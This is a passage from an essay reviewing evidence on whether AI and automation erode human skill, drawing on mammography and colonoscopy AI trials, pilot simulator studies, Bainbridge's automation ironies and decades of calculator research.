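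With AI support, screening caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer (its specificity). Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was within the margin the researchers had set in advance for judging AI-supported screening no worse. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

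Someone who worries about deskilling might ask what happens on a day when the AI is down. Suppose that years of AI support leave the radiologists able to find only 60% of cancers without it. If cancers are spread evenly over the days, the AI-supported hospital still finds more of them overall than the old system did, provided the AI works on more than about 67% of days:

0.67 × 80.5% + 0.33 × 60% ≈ 73.8%

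Even if the radiologists could find no cancers without the AI, it would only have to work on about 92% of days (73.8/80.5) for screening to catch as many cancers as it does without AI today. A hospital could also postpone screening until the system was running again. I find this the most persuasive practical argument for judging person and tool together. Insisting on unaided skill for its own sake could mean missing cancers every ordinary day to be ready for the rare days when the AI fails.

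The calculation assumes, however, that the 80.5% stays the same while the radiologists' own skill declines. The trial can't support that assumption, because it randomised women and reported on them and their cancers, not on how well radiologists read alone before and after a period with AI. That AI system and radiologists as skilled as they were in 2021 and 2022 achieved the 80.5% together, so in Salomon's terms it is an effect *with* the tool. If the radiologists' judgement contributed much to the result, the joint figure could fall along with their skill, even when the AI works perfectly.

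### Off-loading the check

A radiologist who loses skill may stop catching the AI's mistakes, but people can hand some of the checking to a tool. Pea observed in 1993 that computer systems often take over checking for errors or prevent them altogether, as when a computer requires confirmation before deleting a document. If a machine can reliably catch an assistant's mistakes, the user's loss of that ability may not matter much.

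Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the assumptions and the rules of logic. If an AI writes a 10,000-line proof that no human has followed, a small central part of Lean, called the kernel, checks it and rejects it if any step is invalid. The user has to trust the kernel but not the AI, because the check works the same way whoever wrote the proof. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, and they need to do that only once for all the proofs it will check.

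She also has to make sure that Lean has checked the right statement. Take the wrong answer from earlier, 7/8 − 1/2 = 5/8. Unless someone specifies that these are fractions, Lean treats the numerals as whole numbers and discards the remainder when it divides them. Then 7/8, 1/2 and 5/8 all equal 0, so the statement becomes 0 − 0 = 0, and Lean accepts it. It would still reject 6/6 as the answer, because 6/6 equals 1. If the user specifies fractions, Lean rejects 5/8 as well. Lean makes no mistake in either case. Understanding one line is far less work than checking 10,000 lines of proof, but it takes some knowledge of the subject and of Lean.

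Off-loading the check works best when a mechanical test is easier or more reliable than finding the answer. If an assistant says that 8,633 is 89 × 97, a calculator can confirm it at once, however long it would have taken to find the two factors. A programmer can also run her assistant's code on inputs for which she knows the right output, but these tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, so code with a security hole may pass them all.

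Nothing comparable exists for a mammogram that the system has reported as clear. Gommers and colleagues had to follow women for up to two years to learn which cancers screening had missed. Such a delayed test is good enough for comparing two screening systems, but it comes too late for a woman whose cancer has been growing in the meantime. For other questions, such as whether an essay's interpretation of a poem is right or whether someone should take a job abroad, even waiting may not give an answer. Asking a second AI system may well help, but its answer is another judgement rather than a proof, and two systems that learned from similar material may make the same mistake.

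### Who notices when something is wrong

The main objection to judging only the joint system is that some part of it still has to notice failure. Blomberg reports that Hutchins credits the navigation team as a whole with the ability to detect errors. That may describe a working team fairly, but it doesn't explain what makes the ability possible. With two bearings, the lines on the chart will nearly always cross somewhere, so a wrong bearing gives a wrong position and no sign of trouble. If the team takes a third bearing, the lines form a triangle, and a large triangle shows that something is wrong. Someone at the chart still has to know what a large triangle means and call for new bearings.

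Perkins, who held the person-plus view, also recognized this problem. He uses "executive function" to mean making choices, such as what to do next. He doesn't object to people handing much of it over. People assembling a stereo do well to follow clear instructions, and a museum visitor may get a better tour from an audio guide than from wandering on her own. But he warns that in some systems neither the person nor her surroundings perform this function adequately, as when children explore the programming language Logo with teachers who don't know how to guide them. Something similar happens when an office worker pastes an AI assistant's answer into a report, assuming the assistant has checked it, when the checking was left to her.

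Perkins also makes an exception to his principle that the location of knowledge doesn't matter. Besides facts and procedures, every field has what he calls higher-order knowledge, which includes its strategies for solving problems and its standards for justifying and explaining claims. He thinks this knowledge should mostly be in people's heads, because they need it almost constantly while directing complex work, and in many different places. It is also stable and compact enough to remember, unlike the mass of facts in a reference book.

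Those reasons are weaker now than they were in 1993. Someone can consult an assistant on her phone every minute, even at the kitchen sink. By Perkins's own test of equivalent access, the higher-order knowledge might be able to move out of her head as well. I think a better reason to keep it there is that she can then judge the assistant's answers independently. If she also relies on the assistant for the standards by which she judges them, an assistant that gets the answer wrong may get the standards wrong too. It can also produce a fluent explanation of why its wrong answer is right, which a table of beam strengths with a wrong entry can't do.

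Higher-order knowledge can sometimes make up for a forgotten procedure. Suppose the assistant answers 7/8 − 1/2 with 5/8, and the user no longer remembers how to find a common denominator. If she knows that subtraction can be checked by adding back, she can type 5/8 + 1/2 into a calculator and see that the result is 1.125, not 0.875, the value of 7/8. She catches the error by deciding to check and choosing a method, while the calculator does the arithmetic. A radiologist who doubts an AI's reading of a shadow has no comparable calculation to give to a tool. To reject the reading, she may need the skill in reading shadows that she has stopped practising.

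Perkins uses the term "fingertip effect" for the belief that people automatically take advantage of whatever support is available, and he thinks the evidence is against it. Students with word processors, for example, mostly used them to correct spelling and make small changes of style, and rarely to restructure what they had written. He also found that many textbooks contain almost nothing about how people in a field test their claims. His answer to the objection therefore depends on knowledge that he himself says schools often fail to teach.

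It also depends on people keeping that knowledge. Hutchins notes that repeated practices can strengthen the abilities people use often and let the ones they rarely use weaken. A user who adds back every week will probably keep doing it. But if the assistant is right 999 times out of 1,000, she has little reason to continue, and she may have lost the habit by the time the wrong answer comes.

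## The view that automation wears away the skill its supervisor needs

Someone whose assistant is right 999 times out of 1,000 has much the same job as the operator of an automated chemical plant. Both are there for the rare occasions when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement removes the work that maintained a skill operators still need. She wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer controls variables such as temperature and flow, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits.

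### The easy work kept people good at the hard work

Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They have to watch the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects and sends the output swinging back and forth. Bainbridge points out that this timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may perform like a novice when he takes over. If the output then swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his last adjustment was clumsy.

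Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge thinks operators come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. When they take over from the automation, they also don't know what the plant is currently doing. On manually controlled plants, operators would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. And because operators take over mostly when something unusual has happened, they need more skill than they would on an ordinary shift.

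The operator can't reliably supervise the computer just by watching it. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where hardly anything happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but somebody has to notice if it breaks. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions one by one, because the company bought it to decide faster or better than he does. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it's unclear why anyone should trust his judgement over the computer's if the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough.

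Frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice. The most successful automated systems rarely need an operator to step in, so they may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had learned to run them by hand. Their successors would be a case of never-skilling, because they would not have learned those skills in the first place.

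### Experts who pay attention

Salomon mostly asked what learners would gain from a tool. Bainbridge's concern is that experts would lose skill, even if they pay attention. An operator could follow every reading on the screen all day without touching a valve, and his timing would still get worse.

The contrast is less sharp for thinking skills. An attentive operator can work out what the computer should do next before it acts, and so practise much of what an emergency would require. Salomon would count this as mindful engagement, since the operator produces something himself. On both accounts, then, merely watching isn't enough. Bainbridge also gives reason to expect that most people will end up only watching, because an automated job gives them no occasion to do more.

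Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, extended this argument to AI. People who stop using their skills tend to lose thinking skills faster than well-practised physical ones. An ordinary autopilot follows fixed rules, and it typically switches off and returns control to the pilot outside the conditions it was built for. AI assistants take over more of the thinking, such as recognising a pattern in a scan or suggesting the next step of an operation. Macnamara and colleagues conclude that experts are likely to lose more skill with AI assistants than with older automation.

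People who hold this view also think that experts may not notice they are losing skill. A surgeon who hasn't operated for a year knows that she is out of practice. If she operates every day with an AI system guiding her, her operations keep succeeding and she has no chance to find out which parts she could still do alone. Her results are an effect *with* the tool, but she may take them as proof of her own skill.

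Macnamara and colleagues were making a prediction, since they knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Whether it holds depends on how much of the thinking the AI takes over, which varies a lot. For example, software that draws a box around a suspicious spot leaves the doctor to steer the camera, search the rest of the picture and decide what the spot is. The claim about awareness should be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask experts to predict their unaided scores, then check whether regular AI users overestimate themselves more than others do.

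### Pilots without their automation

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aeroplane from each point to the next.

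The 16 pilots' hand-flying was only a little rusty overall, although just two said they even sometimes practised without the autopilot and computed steering cues. While arriving at an airport without these aids, they kept to 47 of 48 assigned courses. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could easily be chance. They had more trouble with speed in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing. Still, they did better than Bainbridge would have led us to expect, since she thought fine timing was especially likely to fade.

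The pilots had more trouble navigating. With the flight management computer off, they had to find their way by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised. All but one could tune in a beacon, and all but one could fly to it. They made most of their mistakes later, when they had to keep track of where they were and look up what came next. Four never set the final course to the runway, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no such errors.

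Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots false instrument readings, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of such faults. This tested more directly than the other tests whether people catch a machine's mistakes. When an altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the pilots were much better at noticing a problem than at identifying it in time. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, including all five who didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones.

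These results do not establish the major declines in cognitive skill that Macnamara and colleagues describe, because Casner and colleagues measured the pilots' skills at only one point in time. They had no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft and no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. Some of the tests may simply have been hard. In one, every airspeed indicator in the cockpit was wrong and 15 of the 16 pilots set off the stall warning, but pilots fresh from training might have done the same.

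An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe gives better evidence of decline. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots until they were proficient, stopping them from flying, and testing them four months later. The pilots' hand-eye skills had survived well, but they had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. The 747 pilots showed the same pattern, so lost skill is a reasonable explanation for their navigation errors. However, airline pilots who supervise a computer every week have more contact with navigation than people who have stopped flying.

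How much that contact helps may depend on attention. Every two minutes or so, an experimenter asked the 747 pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep the skill if they follow the flight while the computer navigates, and lose it if they stop. If so, attentive experts are less likely to lose their thinking skills than Bainbridge's argument implies. But Casner and colleagues measured the wandering and the errors in the same simulator sessions, with only 16 people. A pilot who is generally less careful might daydream more and make more errors without having lost any skill.

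### Degrees of automation

A person who copes badly when automation fails may have lost skill over the years, or may just not have been following events for the last ten minutes. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that bear mostly on the second possibility. They define the degree of automation as higher when a machine does more of the work or does later stages of it. The degree is low if the machine gathers and highlights information, and high if it chooses an action and carries it out.

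With more automation, people and machines together did better on routine work, and people had less to do. But when the automation failed, people who had used more of it tended to do worse and were less aware of what was going on. The harm was most likely once the machine began to select actions as well as analyse information. Researchers disagree about how well this pattern holds in complex workplaces such as real plants.

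These results support Bainbridge's point about operators who have no current picture of the plant. They are weaker evidence for her point about skill, because an afternoon in a laboratory is too short for someone to lose professional skills. They also suggest that the kind of AI matters. Software that marks spots on a scan mostly analyses information. Onnasch and colleagues found most of the harm when automation went beyond that, as an assistant does when it recommends a treatment or drafts a whole legal argument. Nobody has shown that this difference also matters for long-term skill, but if it does, studies of software that only marks spots will understate the loss of skill among people who ask an assistant for the whole answer.

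### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence about AI and established skills concerns software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor is looking partly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

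Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from about three months before the software arrived with examinations on its off-days in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

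| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on that day | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, at about 0.06 per examination in both periods. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so they could have missed a moderate decline.

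The doctors in the Polish study were still using the tools on other days, although Fortune (2025) reported that they did worse after losing them. This difference matters when comparing the study with later ones. Fortune also reported that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and put it down partly to over-reliance.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at about the same time. On 1 January 2022, shortly after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed up appointments, so the four centres took more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues list this as a possible confounder, and they didn't know why doctors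 had referred 37% of the patients in the main comparison. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If the doctors worked faster that winter, they would have found fewer adenomas even if their skills hadn't declined.

We can estimate how much the mix of patients would have had to change to explain the fall in detection. Age is the strongest predictor in the data. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, a gap of 20.8 points. An unmeasured trait that affected detection as much as age does would have had to become about 29 percentage points rarer (6.0/20.8) to lower detection by 6 points. That would be a big change for the same clinics within a few months. But if the true fall was only 1.6 points, the low end of the confidence interval, a shift of about 8 points would be enough. A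 different mix of patients probably didn't produce the whole fall, but together with chance and hurried examinations it might have.

In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 points. Yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier (28.4%), although this difference could be chance. The numbers also fit two other explanations. The doctors may have become so much worse that AI made up only part of the loss, or something about that winter may have lowered detection on all days, with AI adding about 3 points to whatever was left. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation, and point out that it would also make AI look too good in randomised trials, because the doctors in the comparison group would be doing worse than they used to.

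If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. In the second period the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and the 648 they did unaided were not many fewer than the 795 before. (These figures leave out screening examinations and the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived.) An expert with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma in three months if she still looks for them unaided every week. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in so short a time. They say this to rule out other changes over time, but it counts equally against lost skill.

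Their own explanation is closer to lost effort than to lost skill. They suggest that doctors used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might search less actively without the AI. The word "deskilling" in the paper's title covers both lost effort and lost skill, and both would harm patients equally, but lost effort could return after a reminder or a week without the software, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

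The differences between doctors are also less informative than they look. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and it fell further at the centres that had started with higher rates. Budzyń and colleagues note that regression to the mean could explain the pattern at those centres. If some doctors' detection rates were unusually high in autumn partly by luck, those rates would drop more than the others' in winter, with or without AI.

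### The letters and the reply

In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study. In one of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the result but preferred to call it "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, they argue, doctors practise that part less and direct their attention elsewhere, such as to checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. This reading is possible, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure anything that the doctors might have started doing better, so the data are evidence of a loss but not of any gain in exchange.

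Two other doctors, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, pointed out that the study's detection rate excludes sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of growth that can also lead to cancer. They warned that doctors who wait for the software's cues may miss lesions that it doesn't mark. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They also called their study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials to establish whether the effect is real.

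### Norway and Japan

Mori also co-authored a trial that had already finished by then, though its results came out only in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue. The six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then to 36.3%. But some of this second group did only a few examinations in the last phase, and almost no lasting gain remained once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors.

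Pedersen and colleagues observed no deskilling, but they can't rule out a fairly large loss. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. By the equivalence standard Trattner recommends, the result is inconclusive unless a 5-point loss counts as negligible. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary improvement over time could have offset a loss.

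The timing of the tests may partly explain why the results in Norway and Poland were so different. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with and without it. If AI makes doctors search less actively, the effect might wear off once they know that no AI marker will appear. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

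Evidence from Japan conflicts with the first explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The doctors used AI throughout, much like those in Poland, yet their detection rate in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced continued to improve. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies.

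An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this the first robust evidence that long-term use of such software doesn't deskill doctors. "Robust" seems generous. As the editorial itself notes, the study covered one centre, and developers of the software were on the research team. The Japanese doctors could also have improved more without AI, since nobody followed a comparison group that never had it. (The editorial also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but all 19 of them were experts.)

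*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found significantly more large adenomas, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI more often, since the researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics but didn't assign patients at random. If the letter is right, doctors can have a good adenoma detection rate while missing the most dangerous growths, and all three studies rely on that rate or a similar measure.

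### The state of the evidence on established skills

The best-supported and least surprising claim in this area is that people who stop using a thinking skill get worse at it within months. This has probably happened to airline pilots who let a computer navigate, though that is less certain. There is no good evidence yet that an AI assistant has caused experts to lose a skill for long. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, found only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another 2026 review, cites the Norwegian trial as well and calls the findings inconsistent.

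In the Polish study, doctors at four centres found fewer adenomas on days without AI after the software arrived, and nobody knows why. This uncertainty doesn't mean that experts are safe from deskilling. In all three colonoscopy studies, the doctors still handled the camera and searched the bowel wall themselves, and in Poland and Japan they also kept doing many examinations without AI. A lawyer who has an assistant draft every argument for five years gives up far more practice. Bainbridge's prediction is most plausible for people like her, and researchers have hardly begun to test it on them.

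Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. Such trials would also need a delayed unaided test like Trattner's, to distinguish lost skill from a temporary drop in effort.

Hospitals and airlines have to decide what to do before such results are available. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise recommend regular work with the AI switched off. This is a sensible precaution against losing skill through disuse, but the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if AI did lower their detection rate, that much practice without it wasn't enough to prevent the fall.

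Practice in spotting faults may not be enough either. When Casner and colleagues gave Boeing 747 pilots false instrument readings, those who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in training did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead. For the faulty altimeter, the strategy would simply have been to compare it with the other altimeters.

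## How far the calculator evidence transfers

Researchers have tested AI in colonoscopy for only a few years, but they have been testing calculators in schools since about 1970. Many people think this longer record shows what to expect from AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words" and compared the reactions to it with those to the calculator (quoted in Rodriguez Louro, 2025, *Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'*).

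Calculators raised a similar fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* described parents and teachers in 1987 who worried that children would come to depend on the machines and never really learn basic arithmetic. A supporter of classroom AI, writing in Scientific American, recalls that critics also asked what pupils would do when the battery ran out. The writer notes that the College Board, which runs the SAT, now speaks of the "Great Calculator Panic of the 1980s and '90s". Schools allowed calculators, people can still do sums, and pupils gained time for more interesting problems. On this view, writing and reasoning will survive AI in the same way.

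The argument depends on the claims that arithmetic skills survived the calculator and that AI assistants resemble calculators in whatever respects allowed those skills to survive. There is a lot of evidence on the first claim and much less on the second.

### What happened to arithmetic

In *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, Loveless (2004) tracked American pupils' scores on the same pencil-and-paper sums in a national test from 1982 to 1999 and found mixed results. Nine-year-olds' score on subtraction rose from 53% to 63% during the 1980s, then slipped to 60% by 1999. Seventeen-year-olds improved steadily at percentages, from 56% to 70%. Their score on fractions rose from 67% to 76% and then fell to 56%, though the test had only three fraction questions for that age.

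Calculators became much more common in American classrooms in the 1990s and may have contributed to the decline in students' skill with fractions. However, many schools were also deliberately spending less time on computation, on the advice of the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics. National trends can't separate the effects of the two changes, and Loveless, who considers both plausible causes, says that no one can be certain.

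The test's organisers also let a random sample of nine-year-olds use a calculator on ten of the sums. In 1999 these children got 85% right, compared with 57% for children working on paper, and in multiplication the gap was 88% to 43%. The gap shows how much worse children do without a calculator. It doesn't show that anyone lost a skill, because many nine-year-olds haven't yet learned to multiply well, though Loveless takes it as support for the fear that calculators serve as a crutch. The change over time is more worrying, because during the 1990s scores with a calculator rose by about two points while scores on paper fell by about two. Testing pupils only with calculators would have suggested that their arithmetic was improving.

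### Two meta-analyses

Trials that compare classes with and without calculators give better evidence of cause. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 such studies, which covered all school grades but mostly grades 3 to 9 (roughly ages 8 to 15). In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 later ones. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, set the two side by side. The figures below show how far the calculator group's average score for computation was above or below the other group's, in standard deviations:

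| | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart (1986) | +0.14 | +0.64 |
| Ellington (2003) | −0.02 | +0.41 |

An advantage of 0.41 means that the average pupil in the calculator group did better than about 66% of the other group. When nobody had a calculator during the test, Ellington found almost no difference. (Loveless quotes slightly different figures from the same analysis, 0.03 and 0.43.) In Salomon's terms, there was a clear effect *with* the calculator and hardly any effect *of* it, good or bad.

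Most of these pupils were taught the arithmetic as well, so their results don't clearly contradict the prediction that people who off-load a task will later do worse alone than people who practised it. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, the thesis behind the later paper, explains that Hembree's studies compared pupils who used calculators with pupils who studied the same material without them. Her own main results likewise come from adding calculators to traditional lessons. The trials therefore compared teaching plus a calculator with teaching alone, and did not test what happens to a child who gets a calculator instead of the teaching.

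The one clear sign of harm comes from fourth grade, when children are nine or ten. In seven studies of that grade, Hembree and Dessart found that calculator use lowered paper-and-pencil scores by 0.15 standard deviations. That would put the average calculator user at about the 44th percentile of pupils who didn't use one. The loss is small, but many children at that age are still learning to multiply and divide. We can't use Ellington's update to check this result, because fewer than a fifth of her studies included pupils in fourth grade or below. She advised using calculators only for experimentation and recreation in the earliest grades.

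International data show a similar pattern by age. Hodgen and colleagues report that in a 2007 comparison, pupils aged nine or ten scored lower in countries with unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it. At thirteen or fourteen, pupils in the unrestricted countries did better than those in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support for the fourth-grade result.

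The trials also provide little evidence on retention or estimation, both of which matter a great deal for AI. Most trials tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and Hodgen and colleagues found too few delayed tests to draw any conclusion about what pupils retain. None of the 53 studies in Ellington's thesis measured the effect on estimation, the skill a person would use to notice that a calculator's answer is far too big. Hembree had found a positive but statistically non-significant effect on estimation.

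Ellington's results for graphing calculators, which can graph equations as well as do arithmetic, are a small warning about more powerful tools. Pupils who had used these calculators did 0.27 standard deviations worse at computation on paper, although their basic skills overall improved by 0.18. The loss was found in so few studies that two more with no effect would make it statistically insignificant.

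### Calculators and mental arithmetic together

Teachers can also use calculators in ways that encourage pupils to think. Hodgen and colleagues describe an English project in which primary schools gave children calculators throughout, but also taught them to calculate in their heads by breaking numbers into easier parts. To work out 6 × 48, a child might take 6 × 50 = 300 and subtract 12. The children had to decide for themselves when to use a calculator. In a follow-up study, they were more fluent at arithmetic than children from comparison schools and used calculators less.

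Schools that join such a project may have unusually keen teachers, so the calculator lessons may not fully explain the results. Still, the results are what we would expect from Salomon's account, because the children had the same machine as everyone else but also had a method of their own and a reason to use it.

Based on these findings, the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day. It suggests that teachers show them how to estimate a tricky answer before they work it out on a calculator. It recommends freer access for older pupils, so that they learn when they don't need a calculator.

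### The calculator that gave wrong answers

Even a pupil who is good at sums on paper may not notice when a calculator is wrong. To test this, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students at two American universities problems to solve with an on-screen calculator that they had rigged to be wrong on certain questions. They told the students that the study was a trial of a tutoring program.

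In the first experiment, the calculator was rigged for 120 of the 240 students. It added 15% to the answers to two of six problems, rounding to a whole number. In the second experiment, with another 120 students, it added 120% to those two answers, gave the wrong sign for one new problem, and added 3 to the answer to another. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they re-entered a calculation or overrode the calculator with the right answer. Re-entering a calculation produced the same wrong answer.

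| Problem | Correct answer | Calculator's answer | Suspicious students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

These figures cover only students who used the calculator on the problem. When LaCour and colleagues asked for comments at the end, four of the 120 students in the first experiment reported any suspicion of the calculator, compared with 47 of 120 in the second.

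Students who were better with numbers noticed more of the calculator's errors. LaCour and colleagues measured skill with numbers using 28 questions on topics such as fractions and probability. In the second experiment, each extra correct answer raised the odds that a student became suspicious by about 13%. Better students were no less likely to use the calculator, so their advantage came from noticing its errors rather than avoiding it.

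Describing a real situation in the problem also helped students notice errors, at least when the errors were large. Some students saw the subtraction as bare numbers, while others had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. With the larger errors, the odds of becoming suspicious were about eight times as high for students given real situations. Only they saw an absurd answer, a grandmother aged 114. An analysis across the experiments suggests that making the errors bigger did little by itself, and that most of the improvement came from students who could connect the number to something they knew.

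Slowing the calculator down by four seconds, which might have given students time to think, made no difference. In a third experiment, 122 students had a chance of winning a $5 gift card if they scored in the top 15%. They did better on the number questions than the earlier students, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator. Only 53 of 96 became suspicious on the subtraction, and 28 of 94 on the division. (The paper prints 38% for the division, which doesn't match that count.) A chance at $5 is a weak incentive, so we can't infer that people would be equally careless with a patient's medicine.

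LaCour and colleagues didn't compare students who had used calculators a lot with students who hadn't, so their results don't show that calculators have harmed students' arithmetic. Most undergraduates can presumably subtract 1,942 from 1,994, and the last digits show that the answer must end in 2, not 0. Those who accepted 60 as the answer probably had the skill and didn't use it, which is over-reliance rather than deskilling. Missing knowledge is a likelier explanation for those who accepted 3.45 as half of 0.9.

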